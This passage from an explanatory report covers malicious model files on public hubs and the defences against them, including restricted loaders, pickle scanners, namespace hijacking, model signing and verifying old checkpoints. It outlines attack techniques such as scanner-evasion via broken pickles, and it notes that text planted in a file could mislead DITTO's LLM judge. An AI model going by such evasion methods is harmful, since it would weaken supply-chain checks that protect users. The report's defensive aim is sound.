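Since October 2025, PyTorch's documentation has stated that the mode doesn't stop a file from crashing the program or using up its resources, and that memory corruption "might still be possible". Even a successful load can produce a tensor with unexpected values that make later code read or write outside its memory.

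### Models that the mode refuses

To measure how often the mode blocks models, Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle models. They could download and trace the models in 1,426 of them. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model needed a class or function that the default list doesn't include. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

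The refused models used only 36 different unapproved names, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A somewhat longer list of approved names could therefore allow many of these models to load, but someone would first have to check that each addition was safe.

Some libraries avoid the problem by turning weights-only mode off. The text-analysis library flair does this because its models need unapproved classes. Its ner-english-fast model, which finds names of people and places in English, has had more than a million downloads. The model's instructions tell users to load it with flair's own function, which disables the mode. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the file's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reading through its operations and then flair's source code, which few users would do for every model they try.

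A library can keep the restrictions and still load its own classes. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes how Megatron Core, a library for training large models, adds its classes to PyTorch's list and uses a narrow restricted loader for one kind of checkpoint data. This takes more work than turning the restrictions off, but the library's developers do it only once for all their users.

Cherny found a similar problem with `trust_remote_code`, the option that lets a model folder's Python files run. NVIDIA's NeMo framework turned it on for several kinds of model, so importing one from Hugging Face ran any code in its folder without asking the user.

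A library built on PyTorch can also introduce its own loading flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that this widely used library parsed checkpoints unsafely, so a malicious file could run code with the permissions of the program that opened it. A researcher reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, and the advisory appeared on 30 July. Version 1.0.26 of the library fixes it. The advisory is too brief to show whether the library had bypassed weights-only mode, but it does show that updating PyTorch isn't enough if the library built on it is out of date.

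### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single list for everyone with one for each kind of model. It relies on the fact that a library's source code largely determines what its models contain. Before opening a file, the user specifies the class of model it should hold, and PickleBall works out the list:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
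2. It takes the next class from the queue. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall allows files to import and call the function that the method returns. It then adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall allows files to import the class, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats this until the queue is empty. No class can enter the queue twice, so the process always ends.

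Suppose a library has a `Model` class with one attribute, a `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights from a file. PickleBall allows files to import `Model`, then examines `Tensor` and allows them to import and call the weight-reading function. The resulting policy permits two imports and one call, so PickleBall blocks a file from importing a function that runs system commands.

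While the file loads, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces this policy. When it reaches an unapproved import, it inserts an inert placeholder instead of stopping, and raises an error only if code tries to use the placeholder. This helps with models that contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They counted a harmless model as a success only if it loaded and gave the same result as when loaded with ordinary pickle.

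| Library | Harmless models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall opened more of the harmless ones, and the whole gain came from four libraries for which weights-only mode rejected every model. The test probably overstates PickleBall's advantage across Hugging Face, because weights-only mode refused 38% of the harmless models in the test but had a problem with only 15.4% of the popular repositories.

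In 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, a YOLO model referred to a class by a shortened name that didn't match the one in the policy. One old PyAnnote model failed because it needed a class that the current library keeps only as an empty stub for compatibility, so PickleBall's analysis didn't recognise the class as necessary.

Working out a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a library needs a new policy only when its code changes. Enforcing the policy made loading 2.62% slower on average. The real slowdown may be larger, because that comparison used a version of pickle written in Python, and ordinary programs can use a faster one written in C.

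PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, which is encouraging, but none of them was written to defeat it. Scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. An attacker who knew the policy could try to do harm using only permitted functions, by calling them in an unusual order or with unusual arguments. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out. The policies give an attacker some room to try because they permit many more functions than the models need. The flair policy permits 62 functions, while the flair models in the test called six.

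PickleBall also isn't fully automatic yet. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their tool could analyse it, and they used PyTorch's own list for parts of PyTorch that were too complicated to analyse.

### Keras safe mode and skops

Other frameworks offer similar protection for formats that don't use pickle. Keras has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks layers containing compiled code. Skops, a Hugging Face library, loads models from scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. It lists any types in the file that it doesn't already trust, and the user has to approve them before the model loads.

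Digregorio and colleagues found their six code-execution flaws by reading the source code of these two libraries.

| Flaw | Software | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Keras | A model could name an outside Python function as one of its layers | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Keras | A layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turns safe mode off | 3.11.3 or earlier |
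| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, HDF5, and gave no warning | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-54413 | skops | A file could reach dangerous functions through a type that looked harmless to the user | 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2025-54412 | skops | The name that skops checked could differ from the function it ran | 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2025-54886 | skops | A tool for writing model cards switched to a pickle-based loader without warning | 0.13.0 |

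The Keras developers fixed the first flaw with an allow-list that limited imports mainly to Keras's own modules, but attackers could still make use of some of Keras's internal functions. The next fix narrowed the list and blocked several of those functions by name.

When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team declined to treat it as a flaw to fix, but the Keras developers fixed it anyway. Google's team said it would no longer regard safe mode "as a security boundary" and that the name was perhaps a poor one. It also told the researchers that a truly safe mode isn't really possible in Python for files like these, because "models are code". That is a fair description of formats that can rebuild almost any Python object, but it applies less well to a format that holds only tensors.

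### How the word "safe" affects users

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people about these settings, without telling them that the study was about security. The results cover the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. Most worked in machine learning, and nine worked mainly in cybersecurity. They looked at short scripts that load a shared model, rated how comfortable they would be running each one, and explained any discomfort.

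| Setting | Average comfort (out of 10) | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

Both increases in comfort are unlikely to be due to chance. Some increase is reasonable, because the settings do reduce the risk. But four of the eight people who still worried about Keras in safe mode were cybersecurity specialists, and more than 90% of the non-specialists had no such worry. Nearly half of all respondents also failed to mention code execution for PyTorch with the mode off, even though the file can then run code with all the user's permissions.

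Safe mode raised comfort by 3.3 points and weights-only mode by 1.1, even though weights-only mode allows a file to do much less. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the names may be part of the reason. The PyTorch script also came with a note that users would have to get the model's code elsewhere. This may have worried them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may not hold for machine-learning practitioners in general.

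### What an allow-list guarantees

A restricted loader is meant to let a file call only the functions on an approved list. This restriction depends on several assumptions, and researchers have found real violations of most of them.

| Assumption | Case where it didn't hold |
|---|---|
| Every kind of file the program accepts goes through the list | TorchScript files in PyTorch, HDF5 files in Keras |
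| The loader runs exactly what it checked | Both skops flaws fixed in version 0.12.0 |
| Listed functions are harmless with any arguments and in any order | Keras's internal functions |
| The loader's own code has no memory errors | CVE-2026-24747 in PyTorch |
| Nobody turns the list off or extends it carelessly | flair turns it off, though its popular model is harmless |

Developers can fix most of these failures with an update, and they have fixed every flaw in the table. Making sure that the listed functions are harmless in combination is harder, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the list. PyTorch's short default list is therefore preferable to PickleBall's long ones when a model will load with either.

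The guarantee also covers only the loading of the file, so the user still has to trust the architecture's code and the weights themselves.

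## Scanning model files before loading them

If PyTorch's restricted loader refuses a model, someone who needs that model has to decide whether to load it without restrictions. A scanner can help by inspecting the file for signs of malicious code before anyone loads it. Hugging Face also scans uploaded files so that it can warn users who would never check them themselves.

### Reading a pickle without running it

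Software can read a pickle's instructions without carrying them out, and Hugging Face uses Python's `pickletools` module to do this. For the earlier example file that prints "Hello", a scan would go roughly as follows:

1. The scanner locates the pickle. In a PyTorch checkpoint, this means opening the ZIP archive and finding `data.pkl`.
2. It reads the first opcode, GLOBAL, and notes that the file imports `print`.
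3. It reads the remaining opcodes and finds no other imports.
4. It looks up `print` in its lists of known functions and reports a verdict.

The scanner doesn't call `print`, so the message never appears. Files that use the opcode STACK_GLOBAL are harder to read, because it takes the function's name from the stack and the scanner has to work out what text the earlier opcodes put there.

### How PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling decide

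PickleScan, a free tool by Matthieu Maitre that Hugging Face uses, has a list of dangerous functions and a list of harmless ones. It also flags functions on neither list. Its project page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows it reporting a model that imports `eval`, which runs text as a program. PickleScan's exit code shows whether the scan found nothing, found something, or failed.

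ModelScan, a tool from the security company Protect AI, also covers TensorFlow and Keras files. Protect AI says it reads a file's bytes as text, searches for signatures of unsafe code and ranks each one from low to critical. In one example, it flags a TensorFlow model that can read and write files, which would let an attacker copy the user's cloud credentials.

Fickling, from Trail of Bits, translates a pickle into readable Python code. According to its project page, *Fickling*, it uses its own version of the pickle machine to work out what each instruction would do without running it. Its safety check covers more than names. For example, it treats a call as suspicious if the rest of the file never uses the result, as with the example file's call to `print`. Fickling also has a separate allow-list mode that works as a restricted loader.

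### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

A scan is useful only if it covers the instructions the loader will run. Scanners usually have their own code for opening model files, so they may unpack an archive or handle a damaged file differently from the loader.

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that exploited a difference in how PickleScan and Python's loader handle broken pickle files. Each pickle began with a working reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it, and broke soon after that. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python's loader doesn't check the whole file first, so it ran the malicious code before reaching the broken part.

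ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files that differed by one byte. PickleScan warned about the intact file but not the broken one, although loading either file ran its code. Hugging Face removed the two malicious models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files.

That change fixed one mismatch, but others remain. Qin and colleagues, who built the scanner DITTO, made seven malicious files that use less common packaging but still open in machine-learning software. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling failed to scan any of them.

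A failed scan does not show whether a file is safe, but users may mistake it for a clean result. On Hugging Face, a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified in popular new repositories, 685 (7%) had no valid scan result. The researchers inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious.

### What a function's name leaves out

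The same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr` function fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many image models in the YOLO family use it to fetch one of their own methods during loading. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle models on Hugging Face and identified none as malicious. A scanner will produce many false alarms if it flags every use, but may miss an attack if it ignores them all.

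Lists of dangerous functions are also incomplete. In 2025, Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not flag it. The file used a function that could replace the model with another from the internet. Trail of Bits did not publish the function's name.

### How DITTO analyses context

DITTO addresses both weaknesses. It works as follows:

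1. The framework that would normally load the model opens the file and finds the pickle. DITTO takes over just before Python would run it, so the scanner and the loader can't disagree about the packaging.
2. DITTO imitates the pickle machine. It carries out routine opcodes as usual. When the file tries to import, call or change something outside PyTorch's weights-only list, DITTO records the attempt and puts a placeholder on the stack instead.
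3. It works backwards from each risky operation and keeps only the steps that led to it.
4. A language model reads those steps and judges whether they look like ordinary model loading or an attack.

In one malicious model, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two: the import of `eval` and the call that gave it the attacker's text to run. The third stage cut the average record from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. It also makes the language model more accurate, as false alarms rose from 7 to 50 when the researchers left the stage out.

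For the "Hello" file, the language model's input would include the import of `print` and the call to it. The instructions define anything other than loading a model's structure and weights as malicious, so the language model should flag the file even though the message is harmless.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and the three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
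|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 combines false alarms and misses into a score between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × detections / (2 × detections + false alarms + misses)

DITTO had 92 detections, about 7 false alarms and no misses, which gives a score of 184/191, or about 0.96. The figure in the table is an average over three runs.

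The error rates exclude files that a scanner couldn't read, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. PickleScan's 0%, for example, excludes the seven malicious files with unusual packaging. ModelScan's figures imply that it missed seven malicious files and couldn't read another nine, so it caught only 76 of the 92 (83%).

### What the benchmark can show

A benchmark built by a tool's developers can show that the tool handles the problems they designed it for and that its rivals fail on particular files, but it is weaker evidence of how the tools would rank on files someone else chose. Qin and colleagues made nine of the 92 malicious files themselves to expose weaknesses in existing scanners. They also included 21 harmless files because Hugging Face had wrongly marked them "unsafe". These choices favour DITTO, but they explain only a small part of its lead, because PickleScan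 raised more than 200 false alarms on other files.

Even if the 92 malicious files were a random sample of attacks, a scanner that found all of them could still miss up to about 3% of attacks. Attackers can also study a scanner and adapt to it. DITTO's language model adds another weakness, because a file could contain text meant to mislead it. Such text failed to mislead the model in a preliminary test by Qin and colleagues, but a more careful attempt might succeed.

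DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. It normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, which were obvious demonstrations rather than damaging attacks.

Fickling's benchmark results can depend heavily on its settings. Trail of Bits reported that Fickling's allow-list mode caught every malicious file in its own test and passed 99% of the safe ones, whereas Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless files. Both results may be correct, since Trail of Bits built its allow-list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories, while Qin and colleagues describe a default list that accepts only a few of Python's built-in types. Trail of Bits also made its malicious test files by adding hostile code to clean ones, so they may have been easier to detect than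 real attacks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that ten of the 9,544 pickle files in popular new repositories are malicious and that a scanner catches all ten. The table compares PickleScan's false-alarm rate in an early sample, where it flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, with DITTO's. The last row assumes that a person needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| | 25.1% false alarms | 0.7% false alarms |
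|---|---|---|
| Harmless files flagged | About 2,390 | About 67 |
| Malicious files flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.4% (1 in 240) | 13% (1 in 8) |
| Time to check every alarm | 200 hours | 6 hours |

Ten malicious files is probably an overestimate. Zhao and colleagues found 76 malicious pickle models among roughly 363,000, or one in about 4,800. At that rate, the 9,544 files would contain about two malicious ones, and even with DITTO's false-alarm rate, only about 3% of alarms would be real.

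Hugging Face's own labels have a similar problem. Of the 8,859 pickle files with valid scan results, the hub marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" files outnumber the 2,390 false alarms in the example, though Qin and colleagues did not inspect them, so some could be malicious. When a third of files carry a caution label, many users will probably learn to ignore it. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`.

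### Observing a model while it runs

Another approach is to run the model in a controlled environment and observe what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe ModelShield, which loads and runs a model while recording its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. ModelShield identifies which requests came from the model and compares them with 195 attack patterns. Half of its scans finish within 12.3 seconds.

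ModelShield runs the model and checks its effects, so disguising a function's name doesn't help an attacker. But hostile code that stays dormant during the run will pass. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, an earlier tool that also ran models missed 40 of 84 malicious ones. Running a model also executes any hostile code in the file, so it needs a well-isolated machine.

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield identified 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, 93%. PickleScan did much worse than in Qin and colleagues' test, perhaps partly because ModelShield covers 36 file formats and PickleScan focuses on pickle. The comparison also favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that it flagged.

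### Malicious models on public hubs

Published counts of "malicious" models combine working malware with harmless demonstrations, and some much larger counts cover files that are only suspicious.

| Source | What it counted | Number | How many were real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious models among 705,991 on Hugging Face | 91 | Unclear; some were researchers' demonstrations |
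| ReversingLabs, 2025 | Models that got past the hub's scanner | 2 | Both had working malware, but they looked like tests |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | Malicious models among 145,000 on three hubs | 41 | 2 described as real-world malware |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Models flagged in Protect AI's database | 16,977 | Not established |

Zhao and colleagues found their 91 models with MalHug, a system that extracts suspicious code from a model and traces what the code does with its data, such as whether it puts system information in a network request. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle and 15 used Keras layers that contain code.

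It is sometimes hard to tell research from an attack. One account in that study had uploaded ten models with reverse shells that pointed to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The models were labelled "for research use" and carried a warning not to download them, but they did connect to outside servers. Whatever the uploader intended, anyone who ignored the warning could have lost control of their machine.

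The models ReversingLabs found contained working malware, but the way they were compressed made them less dangerous. The uploader had used a format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

The two real cases in Ali and Case's scan of 105,000 Hugging Face models are stronger evidence that attackers use this route. One was a reverse shell that went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield found it, though the downloads don't show that anyone was harmed. The other collected information about the user's machine and sent it to an outside server.

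These studies mostly concern code that executes when a model loads or runs. They don't cover the poisoned GGUF files or the hostile Python files from November 2026, which used other attack methods.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, study the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They call these models "vulnerable". One of them, a sentiment classifier, has more than 655,000 downloads. However, a scanner's flag doesn't establish that a model contains an attack, and all 21 of the "unsafe" labels that Qin and colleagues checked were wrong.

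### The scans Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program, to scan every file in a repository each time the owner makes a change, according to its *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV originally did not detect pickle attacks, but Cisco reports that it can now find dangerous code in common model files such as `.pt` and `.pkl`. A separate pickle scan lists each file's imports on the file's page and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face also scans for secrets, such as passwords uploaded by accident.

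Three outside companies contribute results:

- Protect AI's Guardian scanner looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats.
- JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file to judge whether the code is malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. JFrog says that this eliminates 96% of the false alarms from the hub's other scanners, but that is the company's own figure.
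- VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, has supplied results since October 2025.

Using several scanners makes an attack less likely to get past all of them, but it can produce conflicting verdicts that the user has to resolve. Hugging Face describes its pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof" and makes users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. If any scan marks a file as unsafe, the hub displays a warning and advises the owner to remove it.

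The warning appears on the model's web page, so someone whose program downloads the model by name may never see it. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of the flagged models in more than 5,000 public code repositories. They analysed recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used such models and found no sign that the code checked where a model came from or removed anything dangerous before loading it.

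## Preserving and reopening an old checkpoint

Restricted loaders and scanners protect users by rejecting suspicious files, but a researcher who wants to repeat a 2021 experiment may need one of those files. In March 2025, according to Kellas and colleagues, people were downloading models from pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. More than 500 of these models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. If a developer never publishes a safetensors version, users have to convert the file themselves or keep the software that opens it.

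### Updates that stop old files from loading

Security fixes stop some old checkpoints from loading. When PyTorch made weights-only mode the default, old scripts stopped working for some models in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked. Keras 3.11.3 extended safe mode to the older HDF5 format, so an HDF5 model with a Lambda layer should now load only if the user turns safe mode off. Transformers removed support for custom code in LightGlue models. DepScope, a site that summarises package updates, warns that anyone who loaded such a model with `trust_remote_code` must now edit their program.

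Other failures come from ordinary software maintenance. Version 5 of Transformers came out on 26 January 2026, and the *Transformers v5 release notes* call it the first major release in five years. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* announces the end of support for TensorFlow and Flax, a neural-network library from Google. Users of a folder with weights only in one of those formats need an older version of Transformers or another tool.

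One version of the Transformers library may not run both old and new models. The *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* for LMMs Engine, a training framework, lists LLaVA-OneVision1.5 as working only below version 5.0.0 and Qwen3.5 as needing at least 5.3.0. A laboratory comparing the two models would need separate installations, and the older one would have known security flaws.

Users can't always tell which change caused a failure. In *model weight issue*, krupali4655 reports that loading a model with only `.bin` weights stops at 0% with Transformers 5 and PyTorch 2.6. The user attributes this to a block on pickle files prompted by the flaw CVE-2025-32434, but that explanation is doubtful because PyTorch 2.6 already includes the fix.

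### When a copy is the same model

Preserving a model often means changing its file format, so it helps to define what has to stay the same. There are three possible standards.

| Standard | How to check it | Example of a copy that passes | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | The hashes match | Comfy-Org's "hash-identical" copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The tokenizer, settings and code in other files |
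| Same tensors | Every tensor has the same name, number type, shape and bytes | A correct conversion from pickle to safetensors | Anything else the pickle held, such as a list of labels |
| Same behaviour | Outputs agree on chosen inputs, within a stated margin | An 8-bit copy that refuses harmful requests as often as the original | Behaviour on every other input |

Files with the same hash contain the same tensors, but files with different hashes may too. For example, re-saving a model with a newer version of PyTorch can change the pickle instructions without changing any weights. Identical tensors give the same behaviour only with the same code, tokenizer and settings, and even then the output can vary between machines.

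A program that checks whether tensors are identical should compare their bytes instead of their numerical values. Computers store 0 and −0 differently but treat them as equal, so comparing values would miss a change from one to the other. NaN, the marker for an invalid number, doesn't equal itself, so comparing values would report a difference between two identical files that contain it.

For most research, a copy with the same tensors is as good as the original, though the original file's hash is still useful evidence of where those tensors came from. Similar behaviour is the weakest standard for matching the original, but it may be the only one available if only a quantised copy survives.

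### Old names that lead to a stranger's files

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. In September 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. As Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, explain, this can happen in two ways:

- The owner deletes the account. Programs that request the model fail until a stranger registers the account name and uploads a model under the old model name. The programs then work again, with the stranger's files.
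- The owner transfers the model to another account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face forwards requests to the new address, so programs keep working. If a stranger then recreates the old address, it takes priority over the forwarding, and users never see an error.

The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models in the cloud. Both still offered models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one abandoned account name for each service and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under each name. When they deployed the models, they gained control of the machines that ran them. They also found thousands of public code projects that referred to account names a stranger could register.

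Hugging Face already knew about a similar problem from an earlier report, Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face*. Hugging Face replied that it had an internal mechanism for retiring popular names, but Legit Security had taken over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face blocked that name manually after the report. Saraf and Balassiano also told Hugging Face about their findings, but wrote that the risk still existed.

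Google responded by scanning its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and preventing users from deploying those models. GitHub permanently retires some old names, including those of projects that people copied more than 100 times in the week before an account changed its name. A rule based on popularity would do little to protect an obscure model that one paper cites.

A stranger can also take over an account that its owner has neglected. *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Alon Hertz and colleagues did this with Kokoro, a speech model with more than 180 million downloads. Its developer had last updated it in April 2025. The researchers found a web domain in one of the project's public files, saw that its registration had lapsed, and registered it themselves. They could then get into the developer's account with an ordinary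 password reset.

In a separate test on their own computer, Hertz's team took 87 seconds to alter Kokoro's weights so that the model spoke words that weren't in the text. They didn't upload the altered file, and Antipov reports no sign that anyone else has spread one. An attacker with access to the account could have published such a file as an official update.

### What pinning and signatures add

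Pinning protects against both kinds of takeover. Git calculates a commit identifier from a folder's contents and history, so a stranger who recreates an old address can't in practice produce a different folder with the same identifier. A program that requests the original identifier will get an error instead of the stranger's files. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face recommends pinning for this reason. In Kokoro's case, an altered model would have had a new identifier, so programs pinned to the old one would not have loaded it.

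A branch or tag name doesn't give this protection, because a stranger can reuse it. If the original repository is gone, the researcher has to find another copy and a way to check it.

A digital signature can provide that check. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

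1. The developer's software lists the files in the model's folder, with a hash for each.
2. It signs the list with a private key that only the developer has.
3. A user's software checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

The signed list can cover the tokenizer and settings as well as the weights, so the check fails if any of them changes. Because the signature is a separate file, it works with any model format and leaves the weights file's hash unchanged. A copy from an unknown account is as trustworthy as one from the developer's page if the developer's signature matches.

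Developers may struggle to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the developer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate names the developer's login identity, and a public log records the signature. The Kokoro case suggests that if the identity is an email address at a lapsed domain, whoever registers the domain might be able to obtain new certificates in the developer's name. The log would at least show that the new signature was made after the original.

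Hubs have begun to adopt the standard. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. On a hub without built-in support, developers can still upload a signature file with the weights.

Signatures will help future researchers more than present ones, because a checkpoint from 2021 predates the signing standard. Its developer could sign it now if they still have the original. An archive could also sign its own copy, but this would only show that the files haven't changed since the archive signed them. A valid signature from either one doesn't mean that the model is harmless.

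### Reopening a 2021 checkpoint

Suppose a university group uploaded a sentiment classifier in 2021. It has 110 million weights at four bytes each, so its pickle file, `pytorch_model.bin`, takes up about 440 megabytes. A researcher wants to repeat the tests in a 2022 paper that used the classifier. The table lists the steps.

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch a pinned revision | Later changes by the owner or a stranger | A file that was hostile from the start |
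| 2. Check the hash | A damaged or substituted file | Harmful content in the original |
| 3. Inspect the file without loading it | Functions that a weights file doesn't need | Unusual packaging and altered weights |
| 4. Load it with a restricted loader on an isolated machine | Calls to unapproved functions | Altered weights |
| 5. Write a safetensors file | Objects that the format can't hold | Mistakes that still produce a valid file |
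| 6. Compare every tensor | Missing, renamed or rounded weights | Errors in the tokenizer, settings or code |
| 7. Run reference prompts | Errors that change the output on those prompts | Behaviour on other inputs |
| 8. Store both files with their records | Later damage, if someone rechecks the hashes | Software that won't run on future machines |

When a paper gives only a model's name, a researcher can search the repository's history for the newest revision from before the experiments. If the owner changed the weights around that time, it is safest to keep both versions. A history that begins after the paper came out suggests that someone has recreated the repository at the same address. An older start date is weaker evidence that the repository is the original, because Git lets people choose the date on a commit. The researcher then downloads the whole folder, including the settings and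 tokenizer, and records the full commit identifier.

The best hash to compare the checkpoint's against is one from an independent source, such as the paper or a colleague's copy from 2021. The hash on the model's own page can show that the download is complete, but not that the file is the original, because a stranger who controlled the page could have supplied both the file and the hash.

The researcher should first check the file's format, since its name can mislead. Casey and colleagues identified formats partly from their opening bytes. A ZIP archive begins with the letters "PK" and a bare pickle with the hexadecimal byte 80. PyTorch was already saving ZIP archives by default in 2021, so the researcher should expect one. The researcher can then use `pickletools` to list the instructions in the archive's `data.pkl`. An ordinary weights file imports a dictionary class, a function for rebuilding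 tensors and the type of number it holds, so any other import needs an explanation.

Other files in the folder may also be pickles. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in how Transformers loaded `rng_state.pth`, which records the state of the random number generator during training. With PyTorch versions before 2.6, a malicious version of this file could run code. The classifier works without this file, so the researcher can archive it without opening it.

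The restricted loader should come from PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, because earlier versions have known flaws. These releases are much newer than the software in the paper, but the loader only has to extract the tensors. The isolated machine is a spare computer or a virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or access keys. It holds only the model and the tools, and the researcher erases the machine afterwards.

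Isolation limits what an attacker can reach, but it doesn't detect the attack. The degree of isolation varied by platform in tests by Saraf and Balassiano. On Vertex AI, their code ran in a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, it had all the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them a way into the user's wider cloud environment.

Next, the researcher saves the tensors as safetensors, opens the new file and compares its contents byte by byte with the tensors in memory. This is normally enough if the loader's restrictions were on. If the researcher had to switch them off, hostile code could have altered the weights during loading, and the new file would match the altered version. A stronger check is to compare the new file with the original numbers, read directly from the `data/` entries in the ZIP archive, which doesn't require running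 the pickle.

The seventh step needs the paper's software, which may be older than safetensors. If it is, a short script can usually read the tensors with the separate safetensors library and pass them to the old model code. The researcher runs the classifier from each file on the same machine, one input at a time, and the outputs should match exactly. It also helps to load each version twice, because libraries often fill missing tensors with random numbers. An output that changes between loads suggests part of the model is missing. Comparing the outputs with the paper's published results is a looser test because the hardware may differ.

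Reference prompts are a weak test for rare behaviour. If an altered model misbehaves on one input in every 1,000, the chance that 200 random prompts reveal it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. An attacker could make the chance much lower by choosing an unusual trigger phrase.

Finally, the researcher stores both weights files, the rest of the folder, the conversion script, and the prompts with their outputs. The record should include the commit identifier, a hash for every file, the type of hardware, and the versions of Python, PyTorch and Transformers. Saving the installation packages also helps, because a version number is useful only while someone still offers that version. The pickle file should go in a separate archive so that no program loads it by default.

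### Shared tensors

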